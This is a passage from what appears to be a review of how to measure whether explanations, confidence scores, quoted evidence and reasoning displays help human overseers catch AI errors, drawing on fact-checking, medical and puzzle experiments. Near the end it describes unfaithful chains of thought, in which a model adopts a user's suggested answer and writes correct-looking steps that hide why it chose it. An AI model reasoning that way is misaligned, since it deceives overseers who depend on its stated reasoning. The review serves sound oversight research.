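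One group saw explanations of the verdict, another saw explanations of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw a sentence that only repeated the verdict and the AI's confidence score. People in the first two groups said they had used the explanation in about 60% of their decisions, compared with 34% in the third group. This difference was large, with group averages about one standard deviation apart (d of about 1). Yet the groups did not differ significantly in over-reliance or in how often they relied on the AI, which ranged from 52% to 58%.

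The explanations affected people's behaviour, so people were not wrong to say they had used them. In the group without real explanations, 83% of people opened every source document, compared with only 55% and 57% in the other two groups. The explanations quoted or summarized parts of the documents, and many people apparently felt that this was enough. They used the explanations in place of some of the reading, even if they ended up making much the same decisions.

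The tick-boxes showed little of this change. All three groups said they had used the source documents in roughly two-thirds of their decisions, but a person could truthfully tick the same box after opening one document or both. The 34% in the comparison group show another weakness of such questions, since they reported using an "explanation" that gave no reasons.

The task also affects what people use. In the pilot sessions, participants had unlimited time to decide whether each claim was true, and they often became absorbed in the documents and ignored the AI. Warren and colleagues then changed the question to whether people could rely on the AI, and set a limit of five minutes per claim. These changes shifted attention towards the AI's output. The amount of use in an experiment may therefore depend as much on the assignment as on the aid.

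An explanation can also prompt people to look at the evidence again. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) had 56 medical students and doctors examine 24 chest X-rays for fluid around the lungs. An AI gave a recommendation for each image, and six were wrong. Half of the participants could open a card describing which part of the image to check and what to look for, such as a blunted angle at the bottom of the lung. The card contained no diagnosis or confidence score.

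When the AI was wrong, participants who could open the card looked back and forth between the recommendation and the X-ray an average of 8.5 times, compared with 6.0 for those without the card. They also spent longer looking at the X-ray, 5.1 seconds instead of 4.3, though its share of their total time did not change. Here the best sign that people used the explanation was their attention to the X-ray, which eye-tracking data on viewing time for the card alone would not have shown.

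The results probably differed because of what the explanations contained. Those in the fact-checking experiment summarized the evidence, so people had less need to read it. The X-ray card showed people where to look but left the judgment to them. This suggests that a designer who wants reviewers to check more should point them to the evidence instead of summarizing it, although comparing two such different experiments cannot prove this.

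People can check more without judging better, and looking back and forth can be a sign of confusion. Participants with access to the card rejected wrong recommendations 56.5% of the time, compared with 51.2% for those without it, but Han and colleagues did not treat this difference as evidence of better diagnosis. They also did not collect usefulness ratings, so the experiment cannot show whether participants knew the card had changed how they looked at the X-rays.

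### Three hard cases

Some explanations need almost no reading. If red highlighting shows that a dropout prediction depends mainly on unpaid tuition fees, a reviewer can understand this within a second. If she knows that the student has since paid, she may change her decision immediately. A study of reading time would then count the highlighting as ignored, even though it changed her decision. Short reading times are good evidence against use only when the explanation takes longer than that to understand. A better test would be to change the highlighted fact and see whether decisions change.

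The opposite problem arises when someone reads an explanation closely and rightly rejects the recommendation. Suppose a doctor learns from the explanation that a recommended dose is based on a blood-pressure reading from before the patient's last treatment. She keeps her own dose, so the weight of advice is zero. If she would otherwise have accepted the recommendation, the zero reflects a complete success, because the explanation prevented a mistake. If she would have rejected the recommendation anyway, the explanation did not affect the dose, however carefully she read it. Only a comparison with doctors who saw the recommendation alone can distinguish these cases.

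Even this comparison can miss a useful explanation's effect if researchers look only at overall averages. Suppose an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to follow correct advice and 10 points less likely to follow incorrect advice. If half of the advice is incorrect, people will follow the AI as often as before, and the explanation will appear to have no effect. Researchers have to analyse correct and incorrect advice separately to detect the improvement.

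The most troublesome case is an explanation that only reassures the reviewer. She is about to accept an AI's answer, sees a paragraph of reasons below it, feels more comfortable and accepts it. She would have accepted it anyway, so the explanation didn't influence her decision. She may still rate it as helpful, and she may be right that it made the decision easier. But this is dangerous when her discomfort would otherwise have led her to check the answer.

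An earlier experiment by Shafti and colleagues, discussed in both of Nagendran and colleagues' papers, fits this pattern. AI advice had more influence when it came with an explanation, but the quality of the explanation made no difference. People may have treated the presence of an explanation as a reason to trust the advice. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, written explanations seem to have had a similar effect on people with no experience of AI. When the AI's answer differed from their first choice, they switched to it 77% of the time when it was right and 73% of the time when it was wrong.

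An aid can also do some good just by being present. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong AI answers when the answers listed sources, even though they clicked on at least one source only 22–28% of the time. The researchers had chosen sources with accurate information, and a list of unreliable sources might have given people false confidence.

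An experiment that only compares people who have the aid with people who don't cannot show whether they respond to the aid's content or just to its presence. That requires a third group that sees an empty or deliberately wrong version. If the empty version changes as many decisions as the real one, people are probably not using the aid's content.

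## Measuring whether more errors are caught

Suppose an overseer reviews 100 AI answers, 20 of them faulty. Working alone, she rejects 12 of the faulty answers and 16 of the 80 sound ones. With an aid that lists possible problems under each answer, she rejects 16 faulty answers and 32 sound ones in a comparable batch. A team that counted only caught errors would report an improvement of a third. But she also rejects twice as many sound answers, so the aid may just have made her more inclined to reject answers in general, without making her better at telling faulty ones from sound ones.

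### Discernment and suspicion

The hit rate (H) is the share of faulty outputs that an overseer rejects, and the false-alarm rate (F) is the share of sound outputs that she rejects. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgments from uncertain evidence, combines these rates in two ways. In this theory, each output gives the overseer a stronger or weaker impression that something is wrong. Faulty outputs make a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, like two bell curves side by side. She rejects an output when the impression passes a threshold.

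The distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d' ("d-prime") and measures discernment. The criterion, c, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve: z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is 0.253 and z(80%) is 0.842, while z(40%) is −0.253 and z(20%) is −0.842. When the overseer works alone, d' is therefore 0.253 + 0.842, or about 1.10. The value of c is positive if she is reluctant to object and negative if she objects readily.

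| | Alone | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 12 of 20 (60%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| False-alarm rate | 16 of 80 (20%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| d' | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| c | +0.29 | −0.29 |
| Correct decisions | 76% | 64% |

The aid made her more suspicious but no more discerning. Telling her to be stricter could have had the same effect.

Accuracy can't replace d' because it depends on the share of outputs that are faulty. Suppose an aid raises a reviewer's hit rate from 60% to 80% and her false-alarm rate from 20% to 40%, which leaves d' unchanged. If half of the outputs were faulty, she would be right 70% of the time with or without the aid. If 80% were faulty, the aid would appear to help, raising her accuracy from 64% to 76%.

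More suspicion can still be worth having. Here the aid led to four more caught errors and 16 more false alarms, which is a good trade if a missed error costs more than four times as much as a false alarm. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives a formula for the best threshold. Leaving out any rewards for correct decisions, it is:

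β* = (share of sound outputs ÷ share of faulty outputs) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The overseer should reject an output when her impression of it is at least β* times as likely to come from a faulty output as from a sound one. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, β* is 4 in the example, and with a d' of 1.10 the best criterion is +1.27. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, β* is 0.4 and the best criterion is −0.84. With or without the aid, she is too suspicious in the first case and too lenient in the second. The same paper recommends including surprising but true statements alongside the errors, to measure false alarms as well as hits.

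Because z is infinite at 0% and 100%, researchers often add half a case to the number of rejections and one case to the total, so that 20 hits out of 20 become 20.5 out of 21, or about 98%. This correction can strongly affect d' when an experiment has few cases or hardly any misses.

### Oversight as signal detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. Unfairness is harder to score than inaccuracy, because the experimenter first needs agreement on which outputs are unfair. Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring as signal detection. One of their preconditions for success is that overseers can notice the relevant cues, which poor attention, motivation or training can prevent. *Can we trust the judge?* proposes using signal detection theory to model the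 human judges of debates between AI systems.

People often detect less as a long monitoring task goes on, and researchers used to measure this decline by the detection rate alone. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that this measure hides changes in response bias. A tired reviewer might have become worse at seeing problems, or she might see them just as well but object less often. A better display could help in the first case, while new instructions might be enough in the second.

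In some experiments, AI assistance seems to have changed little except how much evidence people needed before answering yes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, and others had help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendations needed less evidence to decide that a theme was present. Their decision threshold (criterion) was 0.19 lower than that of people working alone, and 0.34 lower if the recommendation came with an explanation. People who could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation had roughly the same threshold as those working alone. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity (d') differed significantly between the groups.

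This is good evidence that recommendations can change how people decide, but weaker evidence that they leave discernment unchanged. Each person judged only ten puzzles in training and ten in the test, too few to estimate d' precisely. A "hit" here meant finding a real theme, whereas in oversight it means catching a faulty output. The lower threshold meant that people were more ready to say a theme was present, which isn't the same as being more ready to accept the AI's answer.

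*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counted caught errors, but its overseers were five language models. The models checked restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements and a set of reviews. When the recommendation came with a detailed account of how another AI had supposedly checked it, the overseers' accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. They rejected almost every faulty recommendation with or without the account, but their false-alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%. If half of the recommendations were faulty, the detailed account would be worth including only if a miss were about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm.

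Chen and colleagues attribute the whole drop in accuracy to the threshold, since d' did not fall (2.4 without the account and 2.7 with it). But the overseers missed so few errors that a single miss can change d' considerably. They caught all of the roughly 285 faulty recommendations that came with the detailed account, and one miss would have lowered d' from 2.7 to about 2.3. The rise in false alarms is clear, but the experiment can't show how the account would affect discernment when errors are hard to spot, because every error was visible in the reviews.

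### Results when the AI is right and when it is wrong

A harmful aid can also raise accuracy. Suppose the overseer from the first example gets a different aid, a fluent paragraph defending each answer. She now rejects only 4 of the 20 faulty answers and 4 of the 80 sound ones. Her accuracy rises from 76% to 80%, the same as if she had accepted every answer, but she catches only a third as many errors and her d' falls to 0.80.

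Evaluators should therefore report results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, because under-reliance can appear only in the first group and over-reliance only in the second. Not every accepted mistake is over-reliance, since people would have accepted some of them without the aid. The overseer accepted 8 of the 20 faulty answers when working alone and 16 with the defences, so about eight of the 16 acceptances are due to the aid.

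Many studies skip this comparison and count every accepted mistake as over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this definition leads to contradictions. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, a person would be right in 60 on her own, and she cannot tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. She would make the fewest mistakes by following the AI every time, but the usual measure would count all ten of its errors as over-reliance on her part.

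Guo, Wu and colleagues measure how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and compare this with how often an ideal decision-maker would. They divide the person's losses into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Someone who should follow the AI in half of all disagreements, and does, can still have a large discrimination loss if they follow it in the wrong ones.

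They applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law-school admission test with AI advice. Explanations had not improved the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. People did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this accounted for little of their loss in performance. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have left most of the problem in place. The main estimate may exaggerate what an ideal decision-maker could achieve, but a more cautious one led to the same conclusions.

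### Noticing, locating and correcting an error

An overseer notices an error when she judges that an output is faulty, locates it when she can point to what is wrong, and corrects it when she replaces it with something right. A programmer may sense that a coding agent's change is unsafe without knowing which line causes the problem, or find the line without knowing how to fix it. Hit rates usually measure only noticing. That may be enough if someone else fully checks every rejected output, but not if the overseer has to correct the error herself, as a doctor does when she rejects a dangerous dose and must choose a safe one.

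A person can also reject a faulty output for the wrong reason, for instance because she dislikes the tone of a summary that contains a false date. Chen and colleagues checked for this by counting "right-reason hits", in which the overseer rejected a recommendation and named the requirement it broke. These made up 98% of all hits, so general suspicion alone does not explain the high hit rate.

People often notice errors that they can't correct. In the carbohydrate experiment from *To Trust or to Think*, some designs made people think first. When the AI was wrong, people using these designs rejected its choice about half the time, but in roughly half of those cases they chose another wrong answer.

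*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured noticing errors separately from correcting them. Twelve experts rated twelve teaching videos, then saw an AI's ratings and comments, said how far they agreed with each one and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's ratings with wrong ones. They used the experts' agreement to measure noticing, and recorded whether revised ratings moved towards the planted errors. Given a randomly chosen planted error and a randomly chosen sound rating, the experts' agreement would rank them correctly about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

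The average error in the experts' own ratings also fell after they saw the AI's ratings, from 0.87 to 0.73 points on a five-point scale. This calculation left out all the ratings that the researchers had altered, so it measures how much the AI helped when its ratings were unaltered. The person who set the reference ratings had seen the AI's comments, which may have made the improvement look larger.

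Evaluations should report speed separately from all of these measures. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people with plain recommendations took an average of 29 seconds per puzzle, while those who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 49. A team with more outputs than it can review may reasonably prefer the faster design, which could let it review about two-thirds more of them in the same time. But a score that combined speed with accuracy wouldn't show whether reviewers had become more discerning or had just stopped looking sooner. A team that knows what its reviewers' time costs can add that to the cost of their mistakes.

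### The most an aid could add

When an aid fails to improve decisions, it may contain too little information, or people may have failed to use what it contains. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, separate these possibilities by calculating how well an ideal user would do. This user knows how often each kind of output is faulty, draws the right conclusion from every piece of information and always takes the action with the best expected result. The ideal user's gain from the information is the difference between their scores with and without it.

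Suppose that 20% of outputs are faulty, that passing a faulty output incurs a loss of 10, that rejecting a sound one incurs a loss of 1, and that correct decisions incur no loss. Without any information about individual outputs, the ideal user rejects everything, because the average loss per output is then 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, compared with 0.2 × 10 = 2.00 for passing everything.

Suppose the user now has an aid that flags 80% of the faulty outputs and 20% of the sound ones, and sees only its flags. Out of 100 outputs, it flags 16 faulty and 16 sound ones. Rejecting all 32 costs 16. Only four of the other 68 are faulty, so passing them all is better than rejecting them, and costs 40. The total is 56, or 0.56 per output. The aid can therefore save at most 0.24 per output, and it isn't worth using if reading and acting on it costs more than that.

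Real overseers usually see more than a flag. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that a person working with an alarm should use two thresholds, rejecting more readily when the alarm goes off and less readily when it doesn't. Suppose the overseer can also read the outputs with a d' of 1.10, and that her mistakes are unrelated to the aid's. With the best possible thresholds, her loss per output would be 0.66 without the flag and 0.44 with it. The flag would reduce her loss by about 0.21, slightly less than it would for someone who couldn't read the outputs.

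Guo, Ustun and Hullman also prove that an explanation calculated entirely from the case and the AI's prediction doesn't help an ideal user who already has both, because it contains no new information. Many explanations, including LIME and SHAP charts, are of this kind. People may still benefit from them, since they can't extract everything from a long document or an X-ray by themselves. The proof doesn't apply to an aid that brings in outside evidence, such as a fact-checking assistant that finds new sources.

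For this reason, the researchers first ask how much an ideal user could gain from the details of each case. If the gain is very small, even a perfect explanation can't help much. Next, they collect people's unaided decisions and calculate what an ideal user could add to them. Finally, they give people the explanation and measure the actual change.

They used this approach to re-examine two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and their unaided decisions did not reflect most of the useful information in the reviews. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI made people about 10 percentage points more accurate than showing them its prediction alone. But highlighting random words improved accuracy by 7 points, and the margins of error overlap, so much of the gain may not have depended on which words were highlighted.

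In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, and their effects on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 points. The experimenters could have calculated in advance, from unaided decisions, that these explanations were unlikely to help.

The method can also reveal information that people leave unused. In a third test, the task was to look at features of a model's internal workings and tell whether it had learned from toxic comments. The three most important features contained nearly all the useful information, but showing five features improved accuracy by only 4 points. A language model stood in for the human, so the result is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a prediction of what people would do.

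### Objections to the ideal user

No real overseer reasons like the ideal user. A rater with three minutes per answer may get more from one clear sentence than from a table with ten times as much information. Guo, Ustun and Hullman accept that explanations containing more information may not work better in practice. The ideal user is therefore more useful for ruling out hopeless tasks than for choosing between two promising aids, which still requires an experiment with people.

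The result also depends heavily on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The flag in the example reduces the loss per output by 0.24 when a miss is ten times as bad, and by 0.48 when it is four times as bad. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the flag doesn't help, because an ideal user could pass everything. It also doesn't help if a miss is at least 16 times as bad, because even the unflagged outputs are then too risky to pass. Teams rarely know these ratios exactly, and they can vary from case to case. Doctors, for instance, may weigh a missed diagnosis differently for younger and older patients. Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest repeating the calculation for a wide range of ratios. This shows how robust a result is, but it may also show that one aid is better at some ratios and another aid at others.

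People may also know things that are missing from the researchers' data. A doctor can see that a patient looks much sicker than the chart suggests, and might do better than the supposed ideal user. One remedy is to also give the ideal user the doctor's unaided decisions. If the ideal user's score improves, the doctor knew something the data did not include.

Complicated cases cause the opposite problem. If every X-ray in a dataset is unique, a careless calculation lets the ideal user memorize the right answer to each one and score perfectly. Researchers can avoid this by grouping similar cases, but the ideal user's score is no longer a strict upper limit on how well people who see the original images can do.

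Some people object to making error-catching the goal. In the comments on Jessica Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, one reader argued that a radiologist who is responsible for a diagnosis may reasonably refuse to rely on a system she can't examine, even a very accurate one. Explanations could make her willing to use the system without making it more accurate. Another reader imagined an AI counsellor that advises a student not to study physics because she would probably regret it. If it explained that the department mistreats women, she might enrol out of indignation. She would score worse on avoiding regret but would be acting on her own values.

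Hullman agreed that explanations may have value when researchers have specified the decision problem wrongly. This matters more when an overseer judges whether an output is fair than when she looks for false dates or unsafe doses, which everyone agrees are errors. An explanation may change her mind about what should count as unfair.

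## Confidence scores, verdicts and evidence in fact-checking

Fact-checking is a good place to compare aids because people can usually settle whether a sentence in an AI's answer is true, even though they may disagree about whether the answer is fair. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users and asked people to judge them with various parts of an AI fact-checker's output. They showed people the fact-checker's confidence score, and also used it to decide which sentences people should check. Using the score to choose sentences worked much better than showing it to people.

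### What a confidence score measures

The DeepMind confidence score is the share of properly formatted runs that gave the more common verdict. On average, 33 of the 50 runs on each sentence were properly formatted. If 20 of those 33 rated a sentence accurate and 13 rated it inaccurate, the verdict was "accurate" with a confidence of 20/33, or about 61%. Because there were only two possible verdicts, the score could never fall below 50%.

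*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes two methods that require less computation than repeated sampling. Developers can ask the model to state its confidence as a number or use the probability it assigned to each word it generated. The three methods measure different things. Repeated sampling shows how consistently a model reaches a verdict, but a model can be consistently wrong. Word probabilities also depend on phrasing, since a model may divide probability between "began" and "started" while assigning a very high probability to the date that follows.

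The DeepMind score roughly matched the share of the AI's verdicts that were right. The AI was right on 60.5% of the 280 sentences with scores of 62% or less.

Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. The AI was right on 87.7% of all the sentences, so labeling every sentence "88%" would have been almost perfectly calibrated but no help in finding the mistakes. A useful score also has to be lower for wrong verdicts than for right ones.

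### Nine displays and a group without help

In the main comparison, ten separate groups of about 72 people each rated the 280 sentences where the AI was least sure. One group used only their own online research, without the AI. Eight groups saw different combinations of the fact-checker's search results, quoted evidence, written reasoning, verdicts and confidence score. The last group saw a short AI-written debate, with one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't.

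People without help were right 67.3% of the time. (A figure caption gives 69.3%, but the appendix gives 67.3%, which fits the other results.) Search results with quoted evidence raised this to 73.3%, the only significant improvement among the nine displays. The evidence is modest (p = 0.023). Even if none of the displays worked, the chance of at least one result this strong in nine comparisons could be as high as one in five.

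The differences were much larger when the researchers separated the cases where the AI's verdict was right from those where it was wrong.

| Display | All 280 sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row. Reasoning and verdicts helped people a great deal when the AI was right, but clearly led them to over-rely on it when it was wrong. The gain on the about 169 sentences the AI got right slightly outweighed the loss on the 111 it got wrong. The quotes helped less when the AI was right, but they did no detectable harm when it was wrong. One likely reason is that a good quotation remains useful even if the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it.

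Adding the confidence score to the reasoning and verdicts made little difference. People were then right 84% of the time when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they still did significantly worse than people without help, as did people who saw only the verdict and the score. It is discouraging that people followed the AI too often even though none of these scores was above 62% and they had been told in the instructions that they could read the score as the likelihood that the AI's rating was correct.

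The debate didn't help people when the AI was right or hurt them when it was wrong, and overall accuracy was 64.9%. The debate contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and people may have ignored it. Search results without the selected quotes also had no clear effect.

Jain and colleagues also tested whether people would be more careful if offered a bonus, equal to an hour's pay, for reaching 80% accuracy. In the new groups offered this bonus, people shown the reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. The advantage of the quotes shrank to 3.5 points and was no longer significant.

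Written reasoning had a similar effect in a different kind of task. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) had 95 people judge whether tutors had praised students effectively, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Adding written reasoning to the AI's verdict made people more likely to follow it, whether the verdict was right or wrong. The reasoning had no significant effect on accuracy, and people took about 10 to 12 seconds per case instead of 6 or 7. Highlighting parts of the tutor's words also slowed people down but did not increase over-reliance.

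### What changed with practice

Jain and colleagues later went back to the same pool of raters, who by then had more experience of fact-checking. Without help, they correctly judged 74.1% of the 280 difficult sentences, slightly more than the earlier group had with the quotes. The quotes no longer made a significant difference. The fullest display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, reduced accuracy to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

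This makes sense if raters had learned to do for themselves what the quotes had done for them. Better raters also lose more accuracy when they follow an AI that is right only 60% of the time. However, raters could choose whether to come back, so some of the improvement may have come from weaker raters dropping out. Either way, a team that tests an aid on beginners can't assume it will help the same workforce a few months later.

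The study could also have shown whether raters knew which displays helped them. After each sentence, people with an aid rated it "not at all", "somewhat" or "extremely" helpful, and everyone rated their confidence in their own answer on a four-point scale. Jain and colleagues left the confidence ratings out of their analysis and published no results for either question, so it is unknown whether raters preferred the quotes, which helped beginners, or the full display, which later did harm. These results would have been useful because few studies have compared so many aids on the same cases.

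### How sure the overseer feels

Reviewers' confidence is also a self-report, and it can change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A team without an answer key may therefore miss errors if it asks for a second opinion only when a reviewer feels unsure.

The clearest example is the first experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, in which 27 master's students solved visual puzzles by working out a missing picture. They answered each puzzle alone, then could revise their answer after seeing the AI's and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a written rationale or a heatmap of the parts of the puzzle that had influenced the AI.

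| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer raised people's accuracy by almost 13 points without making them more confident. The explanation raised only their confidence, so judging the two by confidence would have wrongly favored the explanation.

The rise in confidence was small, though, and no group looked at the puzzle a third time without an explanation, so some people may have felt surer just because they had spent longer on it. Reviewers of agent traces also became more confident without a meaningful gain in accuracy, so the result is at least not unique to puzzles.

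Confidence can also fall while accuracy stays the same. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions and an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. People who saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, or for each step of its reasoning, felt less sure of their own answers than people who saw no scores. They were no more accurate, so their added caution did not help them catch more errors.

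Reviewers' confidence does provide some information about individual answers. In the group without scores, people were right 82% of the time when the AI was right, but only about half the time when it was wrong. Their average confidence fell only from 4.5 to 4.1 out of 5 when the AI was wrong, so they still felt quite sure of themselves when they were doing little better than chance. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor reason to skip a second check, though doubt may be a good reason to do one.

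People's confidence in their own decisions can also depend on how confident the AI appears. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, every participant saw a numerical certainty score beside the AI's verdict. Participants rated their confidence in their own decisions at 5.9 out of 7 when the score was above 50% and 5.6 when it was below, even though the researchers had chosen the claims so that half of the AI's verdicts were wrong in each group.

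### Numbers, words and colours

The same experiment shows how a score can affect decisions without people giving it much credit. Participants accepted 62.6% of verdicts with high scores and 46.5% of those with low scores, but named the score as a basis for only 31% of their decisions. These figures don't prove that the score influenced people without their awareness, because each claim had a fixed score and the claims with high scores may have seemed more plausible for other reasons. The scores were unrelated to correctness in this experiment, so relying on them was no better than guessing.

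People also rated the explanations as more useful when the score was high (5.2 out of 7, compared with 4.7). Usefulness ratings may therefore partly measure how confident the AI appears, which is a flaw in a measure meant to find aids that expose the AI's mistakes.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) varied the confidence score independently of the answer, which avoids the problem with fixed claims. They showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers were badly wrong. One recommended watering a snake plant every day, and another gave a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug that was five times too high. Different groups saw confidence as a label, a speech bubble, a percentage or a sentence about how much experts or sources agreed. Others saw only source icons or no indicator.

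Among people who saw some indication of confidence, perceived accuracy averaged 3.77 out of 5 for correct answers and 3.62 for wrong ones. Answers shown with high confidence also averaged 3.77, and those with low confidence 3.62, so the confidence display affected people's judgment about as much as whether the answer was true. Both effects were small, and people only rated a screenshot, so the experiment provides little evidence of what they would have done with the advice.

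Interviews with eight other users suggest one reason why such displays can mislead. Nearly all of them wanted to see confidence scores, and most preferred percentages to labels, but they disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from its source. Several switched between meanings during the same interview. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its work, so she wouldn't need to.

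More detailed scores don't necessarily solve this. The medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues included a display that coloured each word according to the model's uncertainty, and a diagram with a score for each reasoning step. Accuracy ranged from 62% to 66% across the four groups, with no significant differences. Ratings of trust and transparency did not differ either. The displays did change how people used the AI:

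- **Coloured words** raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, but people did not report relying on it more.
- **Scores for each step** led people to report relying on the AI more, but they did not agree with it more often.

In the second result, the self-reports reflected a real change that the agreement rate did not show. People who saw the diagram also clicked fewer links and ran fewer web searches. They were relying on the AI in place of outside sources, as they said, even though their answers matched its answers no more often.

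The wording of a verbal warning also matters. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal phrase did.

Ratings and accuracy sometimes agree. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* includes two further experiments in which an AI was right on six of ten questions. On visual puzzles, students found a display of the AI's probabilities for each possible answer clearer than written explanations or heatmaps (4.4 out of 5, versus about 3.5 for each of the others). Students were also most accurate with this display, at 60.5%, but not significantly more accurate than with the AI's answer alone.

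On logic questions from a law-school admission test, students who saw an AI's written explanations were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer and 47.0% for those who saw its probabilities. They also corrected more of the AI's mistakes. The explanations received the highest ratings for clarity and understanding, so a team relying on the ratings would have chosen the aid with which students did best. Each group had only 20 students, but the difference in accuracy was large.

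The probabilities were probably of little use on the logic questions because the model often gave very high ones to wrong answers. The explanations may have worked better there than in fact-checking because a student can check each step of an argument against the question on the page, whereas checking a claim about the world requires evidence from elsewhere. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) supports the idea that being able to check an explanation against the question matters. In its question-answering task, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, but explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

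### Letting the score decide who checks

A confidence score can be useful even if overseers never see it. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict on every sentence with a score above 62% and used the majority verdict of several human raters for the other 280. This combination was right on 89.3% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for human majority votes alone. The combination's accuracy rose to 91.3% when the raters had search results and quotes.

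Some of that last improvement may be due to practice, since many of the raters with quotes had taken part before. In the later wave, the combination reached 90.3% without quotes and 90.5% with them. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, so the results may look slightly better than they would on new sentences.

In the puzzle experiment, the researchers similarly calculated how a simple rule would have performed. The rule accepted the AI's answer whenever the AI gave its first choice a much higher probability than its second, and otherwise kept the student's answer. It would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the students who saw the same probabilities and decided for themselves. Although this calculation was made after the experiment, it suggests that the students left much of the information in the probabilities unused.

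Dividing the work this way helps only if people do better than the AI on the cases they receive, which they may not if both struggle with the same sentences. In the DeepMind study, people's accuracy fell less than the AI's as the AI became less confident, so people were more accurate on the 280 sentences it was least sure about.

The method also misses more than half of the AI's mistakes. The AI was wrong on about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, but only about 111 of these were among the 280 that people checked. The rest scored above the threshold, so no person would have seen them. A calibrated score lowers the share of errors among unchecked verdicts, but it can't identify the errors that remain. Teams that worry about high-confidence mistakes also need to check some high-scoring outputs, such as a random sample.

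If overseers do see the score, even perfect calibration may not be enough for good decisions, because people tend to give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports better decisions when researchers adjusted a calibrated score using prospect theory, which describes how people make risky choices. The best score to display may therefore differ from the best estimate of the chance that the AI is right.

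Overseers might also learn to correct for misleading confidence scores. *Learning to Trust* (2026) describes how they have to notice how often the AI is right at each level of confidence, remember this over many cases and adjust how much they rely on the AI. A rater who never sees the correct answers can't learn that a particular model is right closer to 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence.

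## Chain-of-thought displays and agent traces

Chains of thought and agent traces give overseers much more information than a single confidence score, and often more than they can comfortably read. For a test in *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) collected 13 chains of thought totalling 2,030 sentences, or about 156 each. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, agents took a median of 59 actions.

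Chen and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, the OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI apps showed only summaries of their models' reasoning, while the DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral apps showed the reasoning itself.

### Reasoning text and the process behind it

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Suppose a user asks a chemistry question and says she thinks the answer is C. The model picks C because she suggested it, then writes four steps of chemistry that lead to C. Every step might be correct, so an overseer could read the text carefully and find nothing wrong, even though it omits the real reason for the answer. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite research by Turpin and colleagues and by Lanham and colleagues in which models' stated reasoning could differ from the process behind their answers.

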